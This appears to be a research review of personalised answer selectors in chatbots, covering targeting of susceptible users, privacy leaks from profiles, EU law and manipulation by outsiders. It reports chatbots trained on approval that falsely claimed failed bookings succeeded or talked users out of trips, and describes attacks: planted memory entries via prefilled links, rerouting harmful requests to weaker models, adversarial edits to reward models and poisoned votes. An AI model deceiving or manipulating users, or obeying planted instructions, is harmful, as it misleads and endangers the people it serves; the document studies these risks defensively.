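Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data helped little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful often helped more. However, in a setting where a chatbot's attempt to book a ticket failed, the chatbot trained with this filter learned to talk the user out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather. Without the filter, it had learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. A selector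 that chooses from filtered candidates could have the same problem, since it would pick whichever remaining candidate it predicted the user would like most.

The simulation shows that this kind of training can produce targeting, but not how often that happens in real products. The researchers chose the 2% as a setting, not as an estimate of how many people are susceptible. The simulated users' ratings came from a language model, and real people in distress may rate harmful encouragement less consistently or not rate it at all. Real histories may also distinguish susceptible users from others less clearly than the descriptions written for the simulation.

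Williams and colleagues reply that the result matters if even a small fraction of real users reward harmful answers. They cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback taught models to convince human evaluators that wrong answers were right. ChatGPT's sycophantic update in April 2025 supports their concern about optimizing for user ratings, but it affected users in general, so it is not evidence that a model singled out a minority of them.

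### Why a profile makes singling out easier

The model in these simulations had to discover harmful replies that its safety training discouraged, recognise susceptible users from cues in the text, and change its writing for them. A profile-based selector starts with finished candidates and a description of the user, so it only has to learn which combinations of user and answer earn approval.

An invented example shows how little data this takes. Suppose 2% of the share-trading chatbot's users are susceptible, and users approve of answers at these rates:

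| Users | Approve of encouragement | Approve of caution |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible (2%) | 90% | 30% |
| Everyone else (98%) | 20% | 60% |

A selector without profiles can learn only the overall approval rates, which are about 21% for encouragement and 59% for caution, so it favours caution for everybody. If the profile distinguishes the two groups, the selector learns to favour encouragement for the susceptible one. It learns this more slowly because the group is small, but it still ends up favouring the same answer. Out of 100,000 ratings of randomly chosen answers, about 2,000 would come from susceptible users, and about 250 of those would be for encouraging answers. That is enough to estimate the group's 90% approval rate for encouragement to within about four percentage points.

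With eight candidates and a base rate of 1 in 8, susceptible users would then see encouragement about 66% of the time and the others almost never. Across all users, encouragement would fall from 12.5% of answers to 1.3%, so an overall average would make the selector look safer than the generator. The operator would gain very little from exposing susceptible users to the risk, because overall approval would be only about 0.8 percentage points higher than with a selector that favoured caution for everyone.

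A system could single out gullible users even if their profiles have no field for gullibility. Late-night messages, long sessions or a record of following the chatbot's suggestions could indicate the trait, and a neural network would combine these signals without anyone naming it. Deleting one sensitive field may therefore change little if other fields carry the same information.

When harmful answers are very rare, a selector can do less harm than a retrained generator. If a safety-trained generator encourages drug use in one answer out of 10,000, choosing among eight candidates can raise that rate to at most 0.08%, whereas Williams and colleagues' training made such replies common for gameable users. Selectors therefore pose more risk on topics where ordinary candidates already differ, such as money, relationships or how much to rely on the chatbot.

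A selector may also make little use of the profile, as Ma and colleagues' small ranker did. No published experiment appears to show a profile-based selector singling out susceptible people. The argument that one could is based on the simulations and on reasoning about how such a selector would learn.

### The incentive to make users easier to predict

A system that learns from people can raise its score by predicting them better or by making them easier to please. Researchers call the latter an induced preference shift. Krueger and colleagues (2020) describe the general problem as auto-induced distributional shift, in which a system changes the data it will later receive. For a recommender, those data include its users' tastes.

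Suppose a chatbot can give a user one of two answers about investing. A balanced answer has a 70% chance of approval and leaves the user's tastes as they are, so later answers will also have a 70% chance. An exciting answer has only a 65% chance now, but it gives the user a taste for risky trades that the system can satisfy 80% of the time. Over 20 answers, the expected approvals are:

`balanced: 20 × 0.70 = 14.0`

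`exciting: 0.65 + 19 × 0.80 = 15.85`

A system that maximises approval over all 20 answers will choose the exciting answer, and has an incentive to change the user. A selector that scores each answer on its own will choose the balanced answer, because it scores 70% and the exciting one scores 65%. These scores leave out the long-run gain from choosing the exciting answer.

Carroll and colleagues (2022) studied long-run incentives of this kind with simulated users of a recommender system. Systems trained to maximise engagement over time shifted the users' preferences in ways that made engagement easier to obtain. They proposed estimating these shifts before a system is deployed and penalising those that stray too far from a set considered safe. Somebody still has to decide which shifts are safe, because good advice also changes preferences. For example, a user who learns about trading costs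 may lose interest in frequent trades, which few people would call manipulation.

An ordinary selector can still acquire the incentive indirectly, when people choose between versions of it. Suppose an operator tests ten selectors for a month and keeps the one with the most returning users. Each version optimizes only its next answer, but the operator is more likely to keep one that happens to make users more dependent or more predictable. Krueger and colleagues showed in small simulations that this kind of outer selection can bring out the incentive in individually short-sighted learners. Chai's 30-day test likewise judged selectors partly by retention, though this does not show that the selectors changed anyone's preferences.

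Training a selector to predict return visits makes its score directly reflect some long-term effects of its choices. Retraining is a weaker way to bring in such effects. If a user's tastes drift towards risky trades, the next version will learn and cater to those tastes, but retraining doesn't reward the selector for having caused the drift.

Current training methods may limit how far ahead a system can plan such changes. Williams and colleagues tried optimising over up to ten turns of conversation, but training became unstable and the results were not significantly more harmful than with one or two turns. They expect manipulation over longer periods to become more effective as the methods improve.

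### The bans in the EU's AI Act

Two of the prohibitions in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act concern influence over people. The first covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have. The second covers systems that materially distort people's behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

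These bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to the online guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices*. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act, but *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the changes, reports that it withdrew nothing already in force. The amendment also added two prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026. These concern sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, so they do not affect the selectors discussed here.

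The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities looks more relevant to the user with overdue rent. Serious debt could count as a specific economic situation, and the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, give extreme poverty as an example. The ban covers a system with the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so an operator could not escape it just by showing that the selector was trained on approval. A regulator would still have to show that the selector exploited the debt, that this materially distorted the user's behaviour, and that significant harm was at least reasonably likely.

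The law fits other susceptible users less well. Gullibility, loneliness and dependence on a chatbot are not among the listed grounds, so people like the simulated 2% might fall outside this ban unless their condition amounts to a disability or stems from their social situation. The ban on manipulation has no such list, but it refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques. If a selector learned from ratings to favor answers that leave out risks, its operator could argue that nobody chose that technique. That argument would be weaker if the operator had found the pattern in its own tests and kept the selector running.

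Gradual changes in preferences raise a further difficulty, because each answer alone may distort a decision too little to count. The recitals include harms that accumulate over time, so a regulator could consider months of encouraging answers together. The regulator would still need to estimate what the user would have done without the selector.

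## Privacy of the user profile

A selector can treat a user in debt differently only if the profile states the debt or contains clues to it. The user with overdue rent may never have mentioned being short of money, but the system may infer the debt from other things the user wrote. It may store the inference as a list of numbers that the user can't read or correct. The answers it selects may then reveal the debt to anyone who sees them. Solving one of these privacy problems can leave the others in place. For example, encrypting the stored profile doesn't stop the system from inferring the debt or revealing it through its answers.

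### Inferring traits from behaviour and text

Researchers were predicting private traits from online behaviour well before chatbots. In 2013, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel published a study of the Facebook Likes of more than 58,000 volunteers. Given one gay man and one straight man, their model correctly identified which was which 88% of the time. The figure was 85% for a Democrat and a Republican, and 82% for a Christian and a Muslim. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had Likes for explicitly gay groups, so the predictions relied mostly on indirect clues such as tastes in music and television.

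Telling which of two people has a trait is easier than telling whether one person has it. Suppose 5% of men are gay and a test correctly classifies 88% of the men in each group. Out of 1,000 men, it flags 44 of the 50 gay men and 114 of the 950 straight men as gay, so 72% of the men it flags are straight. A system that acts on such guesses intrudes on the privacy of some users and mislabels many others.

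The early methods needed a classifier trained on people whose traits were known. Language models can infer traits without that training, as Staab and colleagues (2024) showed in a study summarised in *SPARC* (2026). They had ready-made models infer eight personal attributes from 520 real Reddit profiles. More recently, Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, used GPT-4o to infer the age and sex of 208 Reddit users after removing comments that stated these traits directly. Their method was right 84.6% of the time. A simpler one, which gives the model a user's whole history at once, scored 92.1% but failed on seven users whose histories were too long. On eight traits of invented users, including income, occupation and place of birth, the two methods scored 86.7% and 88.7% respectively. The scoring was generous, since an age range counted as correct if it contained the person's age.

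Most of a person's posts revealed little. A typical prediction cited only about 3% of a Reddit user's posts. GPT-4o inferred the trait 51.9% of the time from the cited posts alone, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random posts. People could therefore protect themselves by rewriting a few posts, if they knew which ones. But according to *Beyond PII* (2025), people who try to clean up their messages by hand fall short because the work is tedious.

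Inference is less reliable for people who do not fit the usual pattern. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that six leading models misjudged authors' ages when their writing style contradicted the stereotype for their age, and that the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. A selector given such an estimate would use it like any other input.

### Profiles that nobody can read

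A user profile can reveal a person's health, politics or religion even if the developer never asks about them. Many selectors and recommender systems store a user's tastes as a vector, a list of numbers learned from past choices. A trait that influences many choices affects many of these numbers, and a simple formula can recover the trait from them.

In an invented example, two of the numbers happen to measure interest in low-sugar recipes (v₁) and in foot care (v₂), both on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who has the vectors of a few hundred people, and knows which of them have diabetes, could fit a formula like this:

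`s = 3·v₁ + 4·v₂ − 4, and chance of diabetes = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))`

A user with v₁ = 0.9 and v₂ = 0.7 gets s = 1.5 and an estimated chance of 82%. A user with v₁ = 0.4 and v₂ = 0.1 gets 8%. No number in the vector is labelled "diabetes". The individual numbers in a real vector usually have no clear meaning, but the same kind of formula still works.

*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) shows that an attacker can infer personal traits from part of a language model's internal state after the model has processed a person's comments, without seeing the comments. Across 300 invented authors, the attacker's age estimates were off by 6.6 years on average, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median. The attacker also predicted sex, relationship status and education more accurately than by always guessing the most common answer. Ma and colleagues' small ranker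 receives the user profile in a similar form, as one of the generator's hidden states. That state comes from a different kind of model, so the error rates may not apply to the ranker.

*Encoded but Exposed* (2026) describes as fragile the common assumption that user-profile vectors protect privacy because nobody can read them. Being unable to read the vector mostly harms users, who can't see that the system has inferred an illness or a religion, or correct a wrong inference. It also limits what an honest operator can tell them, since the operator may not know what the vector encodes. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, warn that personalised models could sort people into categories without their consent. They consider this more likely when a system learns traits from behaviour than when users state them.

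### What the selected answers reveal

An observer who has no access to the profile can still learn about the user from the selector's choices, because they depend on the profile. The observer might be a relative who shares the computer, an employer, a browser extension, or the recipient of an email that the system helped to write.

Suppose a selector has two ways to answer questions about investing. Option A discusses picking shares and option B discusses index funds. It shows A to risk-takers 70% of the time and to cautious users 30% of the time. An observer who thinks a user is equally likely to be either type sees 20 answers, of which 14 are A. Each A multiplies the odds that the user is a risk-taker by 7/3, and each B multiplies them by 3/7:

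`odds = (7/3)^14 × (3/7)^6 = (7/3)^8 ≈ 879 to 1`

This is a probability of 99.9%, and the sample is typical, since a risk-taker would see 14 out of 20 on average. Removing personal details from the text would not help, because none of the answers needs to mention the user.

The calculation assumes that the choices are independent. If the selector picked one option at the start and used it for all 20 answers, they would provide only as much evidence as one answer, and the odds would be 7 to 3. The observer must also know the two rates, perhaps from test accounts with known profiles. If the true rates were 55% and 45%, the same 14 answers would give odds of only 5 to 1. The result also depends on the starting odds. For a trait that one person in 1,000 has, the evidence that gave 879 to 1 would raise the probability to only 47%.

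Stronger selection reveals more about the user's profile. In the share-trading example, the first user receives an encouraging answer 66% of the time and the second about once in 17 million requests, so a single encouraging answer would be enough to tell them apart.

The best real-world measurement of this kind of leak comes from advertising. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) used about 435,000 ads that Facebook showed to 891 Australian volunteers between 2021 and 2023. The study gave Gemini 2.0 Flash only the ads and had it predict six traits of each person. The table compares its accuracy with the better of two simple guesses based on population statistics.

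| Trait | Guess from population statistics | Gemini, from the ads |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 49.9% | 74.9% |
| Age, in seven brackets | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Party preference | 19.9% | 39.9% |
| Education | 26.6% | 44.9% |
| Employment | 56.7% | 62.0% |
| Income, in twelve brackets | 9.3% | 9.1% |

The ads revealed something about every trait except exact income. However, the comparison makes the model look better than it should, because the volunteers were not typical Australians. About 64% of them were of one gender, so always guessing that gender would have been right about that often. Chen and colleagues also point out that in 2022 Meta stopped letting advertisers target sensitive categories such as political beliefs. Facebook still chose ads by predicting how users would respond, which can produce much the same pattern even if nobody targets the trait.

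AI agents that use outside services leak profile details in a related way. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026), an observer saw only the requests an agent sent to outside services for a user. The observer's success rate for guessing profile details was 18% without the requests, 26% with requests from one area of the user's life, and 33% with linked requests from four areas. The observer rarely recovered exact identifiers such as names.

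### Attacks on recommender systems

*You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011) is the founding result on leaks from recommender systems. It showed that harmless-looking public lists of related items, like Amazon's "Customers who bought this item also bought", can reveal what a person buys or rates. An attacker who knows some of the items in a person's history, perhaps from public reviews, watches the related-items lists for those items. If the same new item appears or climbs in several of the lists at once, the person has probably just bought or rated it.

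On LibraryThing, a site where people catalogue their books, the attack could make 58 guesses per user with 50% accuracy or six with 90% accuracy. On Hunch, a recommendation site, it recovered a third of the test users' secret answers without error. In a simulation on Netflix ratings, it found 4.5% of the ratings of sufficiently active users with 90% accuracy. It worked best on people with unusual tastes, because one person's purchase barely changes the list for a bestseller.

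The attack depends on one user's data changing what others see. Calandrino and colleagues note that a system that ignores other users' behaviour is immune to it. A selector that uses only the current user's profile, and never retrains on other people's choices, would also be safe from it. *P-GenRM* would not be, because it draws on the preferences of similar users. An attacker could also try another method from the 2011 paper on such a system, creating fake accounts that imitate what is known of the target and seeing what the system recommends to those accounts.

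Later research divides such attacks into two main groups. One, attribute inference, estimates traits such as gender or political views. *RAID* (2025) describes the usual method, in which the attacker trains a classifier on people whose traits are known and applies it to the target's data. Results can make these attacks look more effective than they are. In *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, Zhang and Liu (2026) inferred traits from the 20 films that a system recommended to each user of MovieLens, a film-rating site. The first column below gives the share of users with the most common answer in that dataset.

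| Trait | Most common answer | From the 20 films alone | With other users' records as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 72% | 71% | 76% |
| Age, in seven groups | 35% | 35% | 47% |
| Occupation, out of 21 | 13% | 13% | 21% |

The recommendations alone were no more useful than always guessing the most common answer. Adding information about the films, such as their titles, raised accuracy to 74% for gender, 41% for age and 17% for occupation, and adding other users' viewing records raised it further. The leak was much weaker than with Facebook ads, perhaps because 20 films contain less information about a person than hundreds of ads do.

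Membership inference tests whether a system used a particular person's data. This could reveal, for example, that the person had a certain illness, if everyone in the data had it. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that membership inference is harder with recommenders than with other models, since a person's recommendations may match their history simply because the items are popular or similar users liked them. *Reference Recommendation based Membership Inference Attack against Hybrid-based Recommender Systems* (2025) adds that earlier studies often used an unrealistically easy test, comparing users in the training data with new users who had no history.

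Systems built on language models carry a further risk, because an operator may put some users' records in the prompt as examples, and an attacker may be able to tell whose records they are. *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, by He, Chen and colleagues (2025), describes two ways to do this. In the first, the attacker sends an ordinary request with the victim's history and counts how many of the victim's earlier recommendations come back. In the second, the attacker alters the history and checks whether the recommendations stay the same, which suggests that the model is repeating an example. The attacks worked on open models from several companies, and instructions not to reveal the prompt gave little protection. The attacker must already know the victim's history, so the attacks reveal only that the system used it.

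### Remedies and their costs

**Processing on the device.** A phone or laptop could keep the profile and choose among candidates that a server has written. Sending the candidates would take little data, even with the hidden states that Ma and colleagues' ranker uses, which would take up less than half a megabyte for 64 candidates. But their ranker also needs the generator's hidden state for the profile, so the device would have to run a seven-billion-parameter model or send the profile to the server. The personal version proposed in *Language Ranker* would avoid this by storing the user's tastes in the ranker's parameters.

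Keeping the profile off the server means that the generator can't write candidates to suit the user. *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026) addresses this by having a model on the user's device revise the server's drafts. This causes a delay averaging 16 to 26 seconds per request, depending on the model's size. According to the paper, the question alone can also reveal a good deal about the person asking.

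In a conversation, the server needs a record of which candidate the user saw to generate the next reply, so it collects the selector's choices one by one. After 20 choices, it could make the same calculation as the observer in the investing example. Only a generator that also runs on the device would prevent this.

**Differential privacy.** This is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a result. A procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and for every possible set of results S:

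`P(result in S, using D) ≤ e^ε · P(result in S, using D′)`

A small ε means strong protection, and developers usually achieve it by adding random noise during training. With a selector trained this way, nobody can tell with much confidence whether a given person's choices were in the training data. The noise makes the selector less accurate, especially about small groups and rare tastes. The guarantee covers only the training data. A selector trained with differential privacy can still learn that people who write at three in the morning tend to be in debt, and apply this to a new user.

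An operator could instead apply the limit to each choice, treating the profile as the data to protect. In the investing example, changing the user's type changes the chance of A by a factor of 7/3, which makes ε about 0.85 per choice. With ε = 0.1, 20 choices could shift an observer's odds by at most a factor of e², or about 7.4. The selector would then have to show A to risk-takers 52.5% of the time and to cautious users 47.5%. Both would see A 50% of the time without any personalisation, so protection this strong removes seven-eighths of the personalisation.

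Less drastic defenses change only some of the outputs. *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2026) proposes replacing some of the recommended items to hide a user's trait. Replacing more items protects the trait better but makes the recommendations less useful.

**Coarse or short-lived profiles.** A system can keep broad groups instead of individual records, or delete records after a few weeks. This may make its selections moderately worse. In the simulation by Fradkin and colleagues, a selector that had seen 40 choices kept about half of the advantage of knowing a user's tastes exactly. The same result shows how quickly a system can rebuild a deleted profile. Broad groups also don't protect users if the group itself is sensitive, such as "people in financial difficulty".

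**Profiles in plain language.** If the profile is a written paragraph, users can read what the system has recorded about them, correct mistakes and notice entries that somebody else has planted. Nobody appears to have measured how much worse a selector performs with an editable paragraph than with a vector. It probably performs somewhat worse, because a paragraph leaves out small regularities in a person's choices, but corrections could improve the results for users whose profiles were wrong. The main weakness is that the selector may still infer "has money problems" from recent messages after the user deletes it. The deletion has an effect only if the selector uses no information about the user except the paragraph.

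### European rules on profiling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate things like a person's health, preferences or behaviour, which covers most selectors with a user profile. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the article covers data that reveal sexual orientation only indirectly, such as a spouse's name. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the prohibition applies even if the information is wrong or the company wasn't trying to obtain it. An operator therefore can't defend itself by saying that it never meant the profile to encode religion, although a regulator would still have to show that the profile does.

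Under the GDPR, people can ask for a copy of their data and have errors corrected, but these rights are hard to use when the data are several thousand unlabelled numbers. They can also refuse profiling for direct marketing. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Choosing a chatbot's answer would rarely have such effects, but choosing which loan terms to offer someone might.

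In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, separately from the AI Act changes that took effect in 2026. The amendments are still under negotiation. One would have narrowed the definition of personal data, which might have left some stored vectors outside the GDPR. The member states rejected that change in the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October 2026, as White (2026) reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. An earlier draft of their position had also dropped a plan to weaken Article 22, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

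The member states want to allow some use of sensitive data in training AI models, with safeguards. This could make it easier to train a selector on choices that happen to reveal users' health or religion. The European Parliament had not settled its position by 22 October, and the privacy group noyb has analysed more than 1,000 amendments proposed there. The current GDPR rules apply until the two sides agree.

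The Digital Services Act also bars online platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses the GDPR's sensitive categories, and from showing any profiling-based ads to users they are reasonably certain are minors. The largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, does not list the act among the laws to be amended.

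These rules would cover a selector that picks ads on Facebook. They fit chatbots less well, because the act defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' content and spreads it to the public. A chatbot's answer normally goes to one person. A chatbot company could voluntarily offer the same choice, with a setting that makes the selector score candidates without the profile.

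## Manipulation of the selector by outsiders

A broker gains when a chatbot recommends its trading app, even though it owns neither the chatbot nor the selector. The broker manipulates the selector if it deliberately changes something the selector reads or learns from so that the selector chooses answers naming the app more often.

The selector may also choose the same answer without any outside influence. It may have learned that users in debt approve of such answers, in which case the selector itself is manipulating the user, or it may overrate the answer by mistake. To check for outside influence, the operator can remove the broker's contribution, such as a web page or a set of votes, and see whether the selector chooses a different answer. The cause matters because better training data may permanently fix a mistake, but a broker can look for a new trick when the old one stops working.

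An outsider can influence the candidates, the profile, or the feedback that the selector learns from:

| Point of entry | Example | Whose answers change | When the effect ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | A web page that the generator reads and quotes | Anyone whose question leads to that page | When the generator stops using the page |
| Profile | A planted note that the user trusts the broker | One user | When someone deletes the note |
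| Feedback | Fake accounts that approve of answers naming the broker | Possibly everyone | When the operator retrains without the fake votes |

### Text written to win the ranking

In the basic design, the generator writes every candidate, so outsiders cannot submit their own. But many a chatbot searches the web before it answers, and a candidate may repeat phrases from the pages it finds. Suppose one candidate in ten repeats a broker's sales pitch and the selector always scores those candidates highest. With eight candidates, the user sees the pitch 57% of the time.

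Most of the evidence comes from product search, where outsiders write the competing texts themselves. *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (2024), an early demonstration, used a catalogue of fictitious coffee machines. Adding a string of text to the page of a machine that a language model had not recommended made the model list it first.

*GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of editing an item's description to raise its rank. Each edit changed one item in a list of seven to ten, and the test was repeated with 729 items, 9% of which ranked first before any edit. The most effective method tried different wordings on the ranking system and kept the ones that did well. It moved 24% of items to first place, after an average of 74 trial rankings each. A general rewrite in a more appealing style moved 22% without any access to the ranking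 system, so effective manipulation can look much like ordinary marketing.

Results of this kind depend heavily on the test. Items edited by one earlier method climbed on average 25% of the way from last place to first under that method's own evaluation script, but the same texts climbed only 5% of the way under the shared test.

The main rankers in this study were general language models that read the whole list, whereas a selector scores each candidate separately. Nimase and colleagues also tested one model that is more like a selector, and different edits worked on it. Adding quotations raised an item's rank with every language model but lowered it with this one. A short summary at the top of the description helped far more with this model than with any of the others.

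Many selectors are reward models, which Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They took answers that a benchmark marks as worse and made small changes to letters and words, trying to get each one scored above the better answer. This worked on 93% of the worse answers with a three-billion-parameter reward model, but it took around 25,000 scored versions per answer on average. An operator can therefore make such attacks much harder by keeping the selector's scores secret.

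Similar tricks in the user's request can also manipulate routers, which choose a model before any answer exists. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, found strings of text that make a router send almost any request to the more expensive model. Filters for unnatural text do not reliably stop this, because the strings can be worded fairly naturally. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, instead added text to harmful requests that made one router send most of them to a weaker model with poorer safeguards. The share that got a harmful response rose from 42.8% to 73.4%.

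### Entries planted in the profile

An outsider can write a user's request through a link that opens an assistant with the request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found companies using such links to plant commercial preferences in assistants' memories. A button on a website offers to summarise the page with AI, but the request it fills in also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. One financial blog used this method to promote itself as a source on cryptocurrency and finance.

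Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind in links from email traffic. The requests came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries. Free software for making the buttons was easy to find. Microsoft counted attempts and gives no success rate. It notes that the results varied between assistants and over time, and that some tricks reported earlier no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot.

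A planted entry is a tiny share of the data, but a selector may consult it for every answer. Suppose the generator names the broker in 5% of candidates, and the entry makes the selector pick one of those whenever it can. With eight candidates, the user sees the broker's name 34% of the time instead of 5%. If the entry is also in the generator's prompt and raises the share of candidates naming the broker to 20%, the user sees the name 83% of the time. Ma and colleagues' small ranker barely used the profile, and with a selector like that, the entry would work mainly through the prompt.

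Laboratory attacks on memory have often succeeded. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites an earlier attack that got its entries into an AI agent's memory over 95% of the time and achieved its aim 70% of the time, though under idealised conditions. The user does not have to click anything, since an assistant that searches the web can save instructions from a malicious page during its normal work (*When Agents Remember Too Much*, 2026). *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving memories freely exposes an assistant to attack but also improves its performance on long tasks, so reducing what it stores has a drawback.

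A profile built from behaviour gives outsiders a slower way to manipulate the selector. *The Like Trap* (2026) studies an attacker who knows a target's biography and publishes one batch of posts tailored to it. If the target likes one of the posts, the system recommends more of the batch, eventually including posts that suit the target poorly. The target in this study was an AI agent playing a person, and real people might not respond to the posts as readily.

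### Fake accounts and votes

Fake accounts have long been a problem for recommender systems. An attacker who wants to promote an obscure book can have each account "like" both that book and a more popular one. The system learns that the two go together and recommends the obscure book to real readers of the popular one. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to reduce the number of accounts an attack needs. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar link between two products on a recommender built from a language model.

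Votes on a chatbot's answers can have a similar effect. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who gets a chatbot to pick at random between a true and a false statement, then gives a thumbs up whenever it picks the false one. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on these votes mixed with ordinary feedback. They then asked the model, without the attacker's instructions, to choose between true and false statements.

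| System | What the attacker controlled | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Book recommender | 0.1% of accounts | Book in the top 20 for 1.14% of targeted users |
| Book recommender | 0.05% of accounts | Book in the top 20 for 0.38% of targeted users |
| Recommender for industrial products | 1% of user histories | Product in the top 10 43 percentage points more often, right after a chosen popular product |
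| Chatbot, invented animal | 200 of 2,000 training examples | False claim chosen 51% to 65% of the time, up from 5% |
| Chatbot, false financial news | 100 examples added to 10,000 ordinary ones | False claim chosen 73% of the time, up from 34% |

The effect on industrial products was so large partly because it was measured only among users who had just interacted with the popular product. If one user in 200 had done so, the increase across all users would be about 0.2 percentage points, which an operator watching overall averages could easily miss. Without the link to a popular product, the same number of fake histories had almost no effect.

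The chatbot results were much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave false answers only 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of solutions after 200 poisoned examples. A different training method also reduced the effect on multiple-choice questions to about 11 percentage points. The multiple-choice results are more relevant to a selector, because it chooses among finished texts. However, fake votes cannot make a selector show a false claim that the generator never writes, or make it often show one that the generator very rarely writes.

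Hillel and colleagues found that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of fake votes, and that adding ordinary feedback did little to dilute them. They suggest this is because the ordinary feedback was mostly about other things. Honest votes on the same question might protect better, but if the selector uses profiles, an attacker can target one kind of user, for whom there are fewer such votes. Suppose the share-trading chatbot has 100,000 ratings of randomly chosen answers, and users approve of encouragement 20% of the time and caution 60% of the time. To make encouragement look more popular with everyone, an attacker needs just over 12,500 fake approvals. If the selector learns separately about a group that makes up 2% of users, just over 250 approvals from accounts imitating that group are enough. Personalisation cuts the number of fake approvals needed by a factor of 50,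 although a selector that also draws on other groups' votes would be harder to shift.

### Users who steer their own selector

Ordinary users also change their behaviour to influence what a system shows them. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people use a music player. They told some participants that the system relied mainly on likes and dislikes, and others that it relied mainly on listening time. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average and the second 6.4, although the player's choice of songs did not depend on their behaviour.

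In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described steering recommendations in their own lives. This figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers and its results varied widely between runs. Some participants said they avoided "liking" songs they enjoyed so the system would not show them too many similar ones. One "liked" a song they hated because they wanted more music by the same band. Others used private browsing or kept several accounts.

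A user who "likes" cautious answers about money just to see more of them is giving a false signal, but it would be odd to call this manipulation. The system is supposed to serve that user, and the product offers no other way to set the preference. The case is different if the signals also change other people's answers. One person's insincere likes will rarely affect anyone else, but a thousand coordinated accounts could change what strangers see.

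Users can also manipulate a system to get around legitimate limits. A teenager might imitate an adult to avoid age restrictions, or someone might reword a harmful request so that a router sends it to a less protected model. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes a milder case, in which a customer pays for a cheap service and tries to get answers from the expensive model. An editable profile would let users set their preferences openly and make the remaining attempts to mislead the system easier to recognise.

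### Whether a small selector is easier to fool

A small selector has less capacity than the generator and often less varied training data, so it may rely more on surface features that an outsider can copy. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence from tests of three routers that use lightweight methods and a fourth that is a language model with eight billion parameters. For each router, the table gives the share of correctly routed requests that went to the wrong model after text was added.

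| Attack | Attacker sees the router's scores | Small classifier | Matrix factorisation | Similarity to past requests | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths question to the stronger model | Yes | 99% | 99% | 90% | 86% |
| Maths question to the stronger model | No | 90% | 63% | 79% | 41% |
| Maths question to the weaker model | Yes | 74% | 95% | 71% | 10% |
| Maths question to the weaker model | No | 39% | 77% | 18% | 30% |
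| Harmful request to the weaker model | Yes | 23% | 92% | 45% | 9% |
| Harmful request to the weaker model | No | 14% | 63% | 10% | 36% |

The large model was the hardest to fool in four of the six tests. It had no clear advantage in the other two, and the routers also differ in method, so size may not be the whole explanation. Ma and colleagues' ranker relies on the generator's hidden states, so its resistance to manipulation is even harder to predict. It might benefit from the generator's understanding or be fooled by the same inputs, and nobody appears to have tested which.

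The counter-argument is that a small model is easier to repair. A small ranker like the one in *Language Ranker* trains quickly, so an operator could test many versions against known attacks. If one turned out to be compromised, the operator could restore an earlier version without changing the generator.

Tamber and colleagues show that retraining can work well. They trained a search-ranking model with 0.6 billion parameters on examples of attacks. Before training, inserting an unrelated sentence into a good passage raised the passage's score 21% of the time. Afterwards, it did so 0.3% of the time, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. But training on inserted sentences alone did not protect the model against changes to letters and words. A combination of methods reduced the success rate of one such attack from 94% to 81%, and other attacks still worked over 90% of the time.

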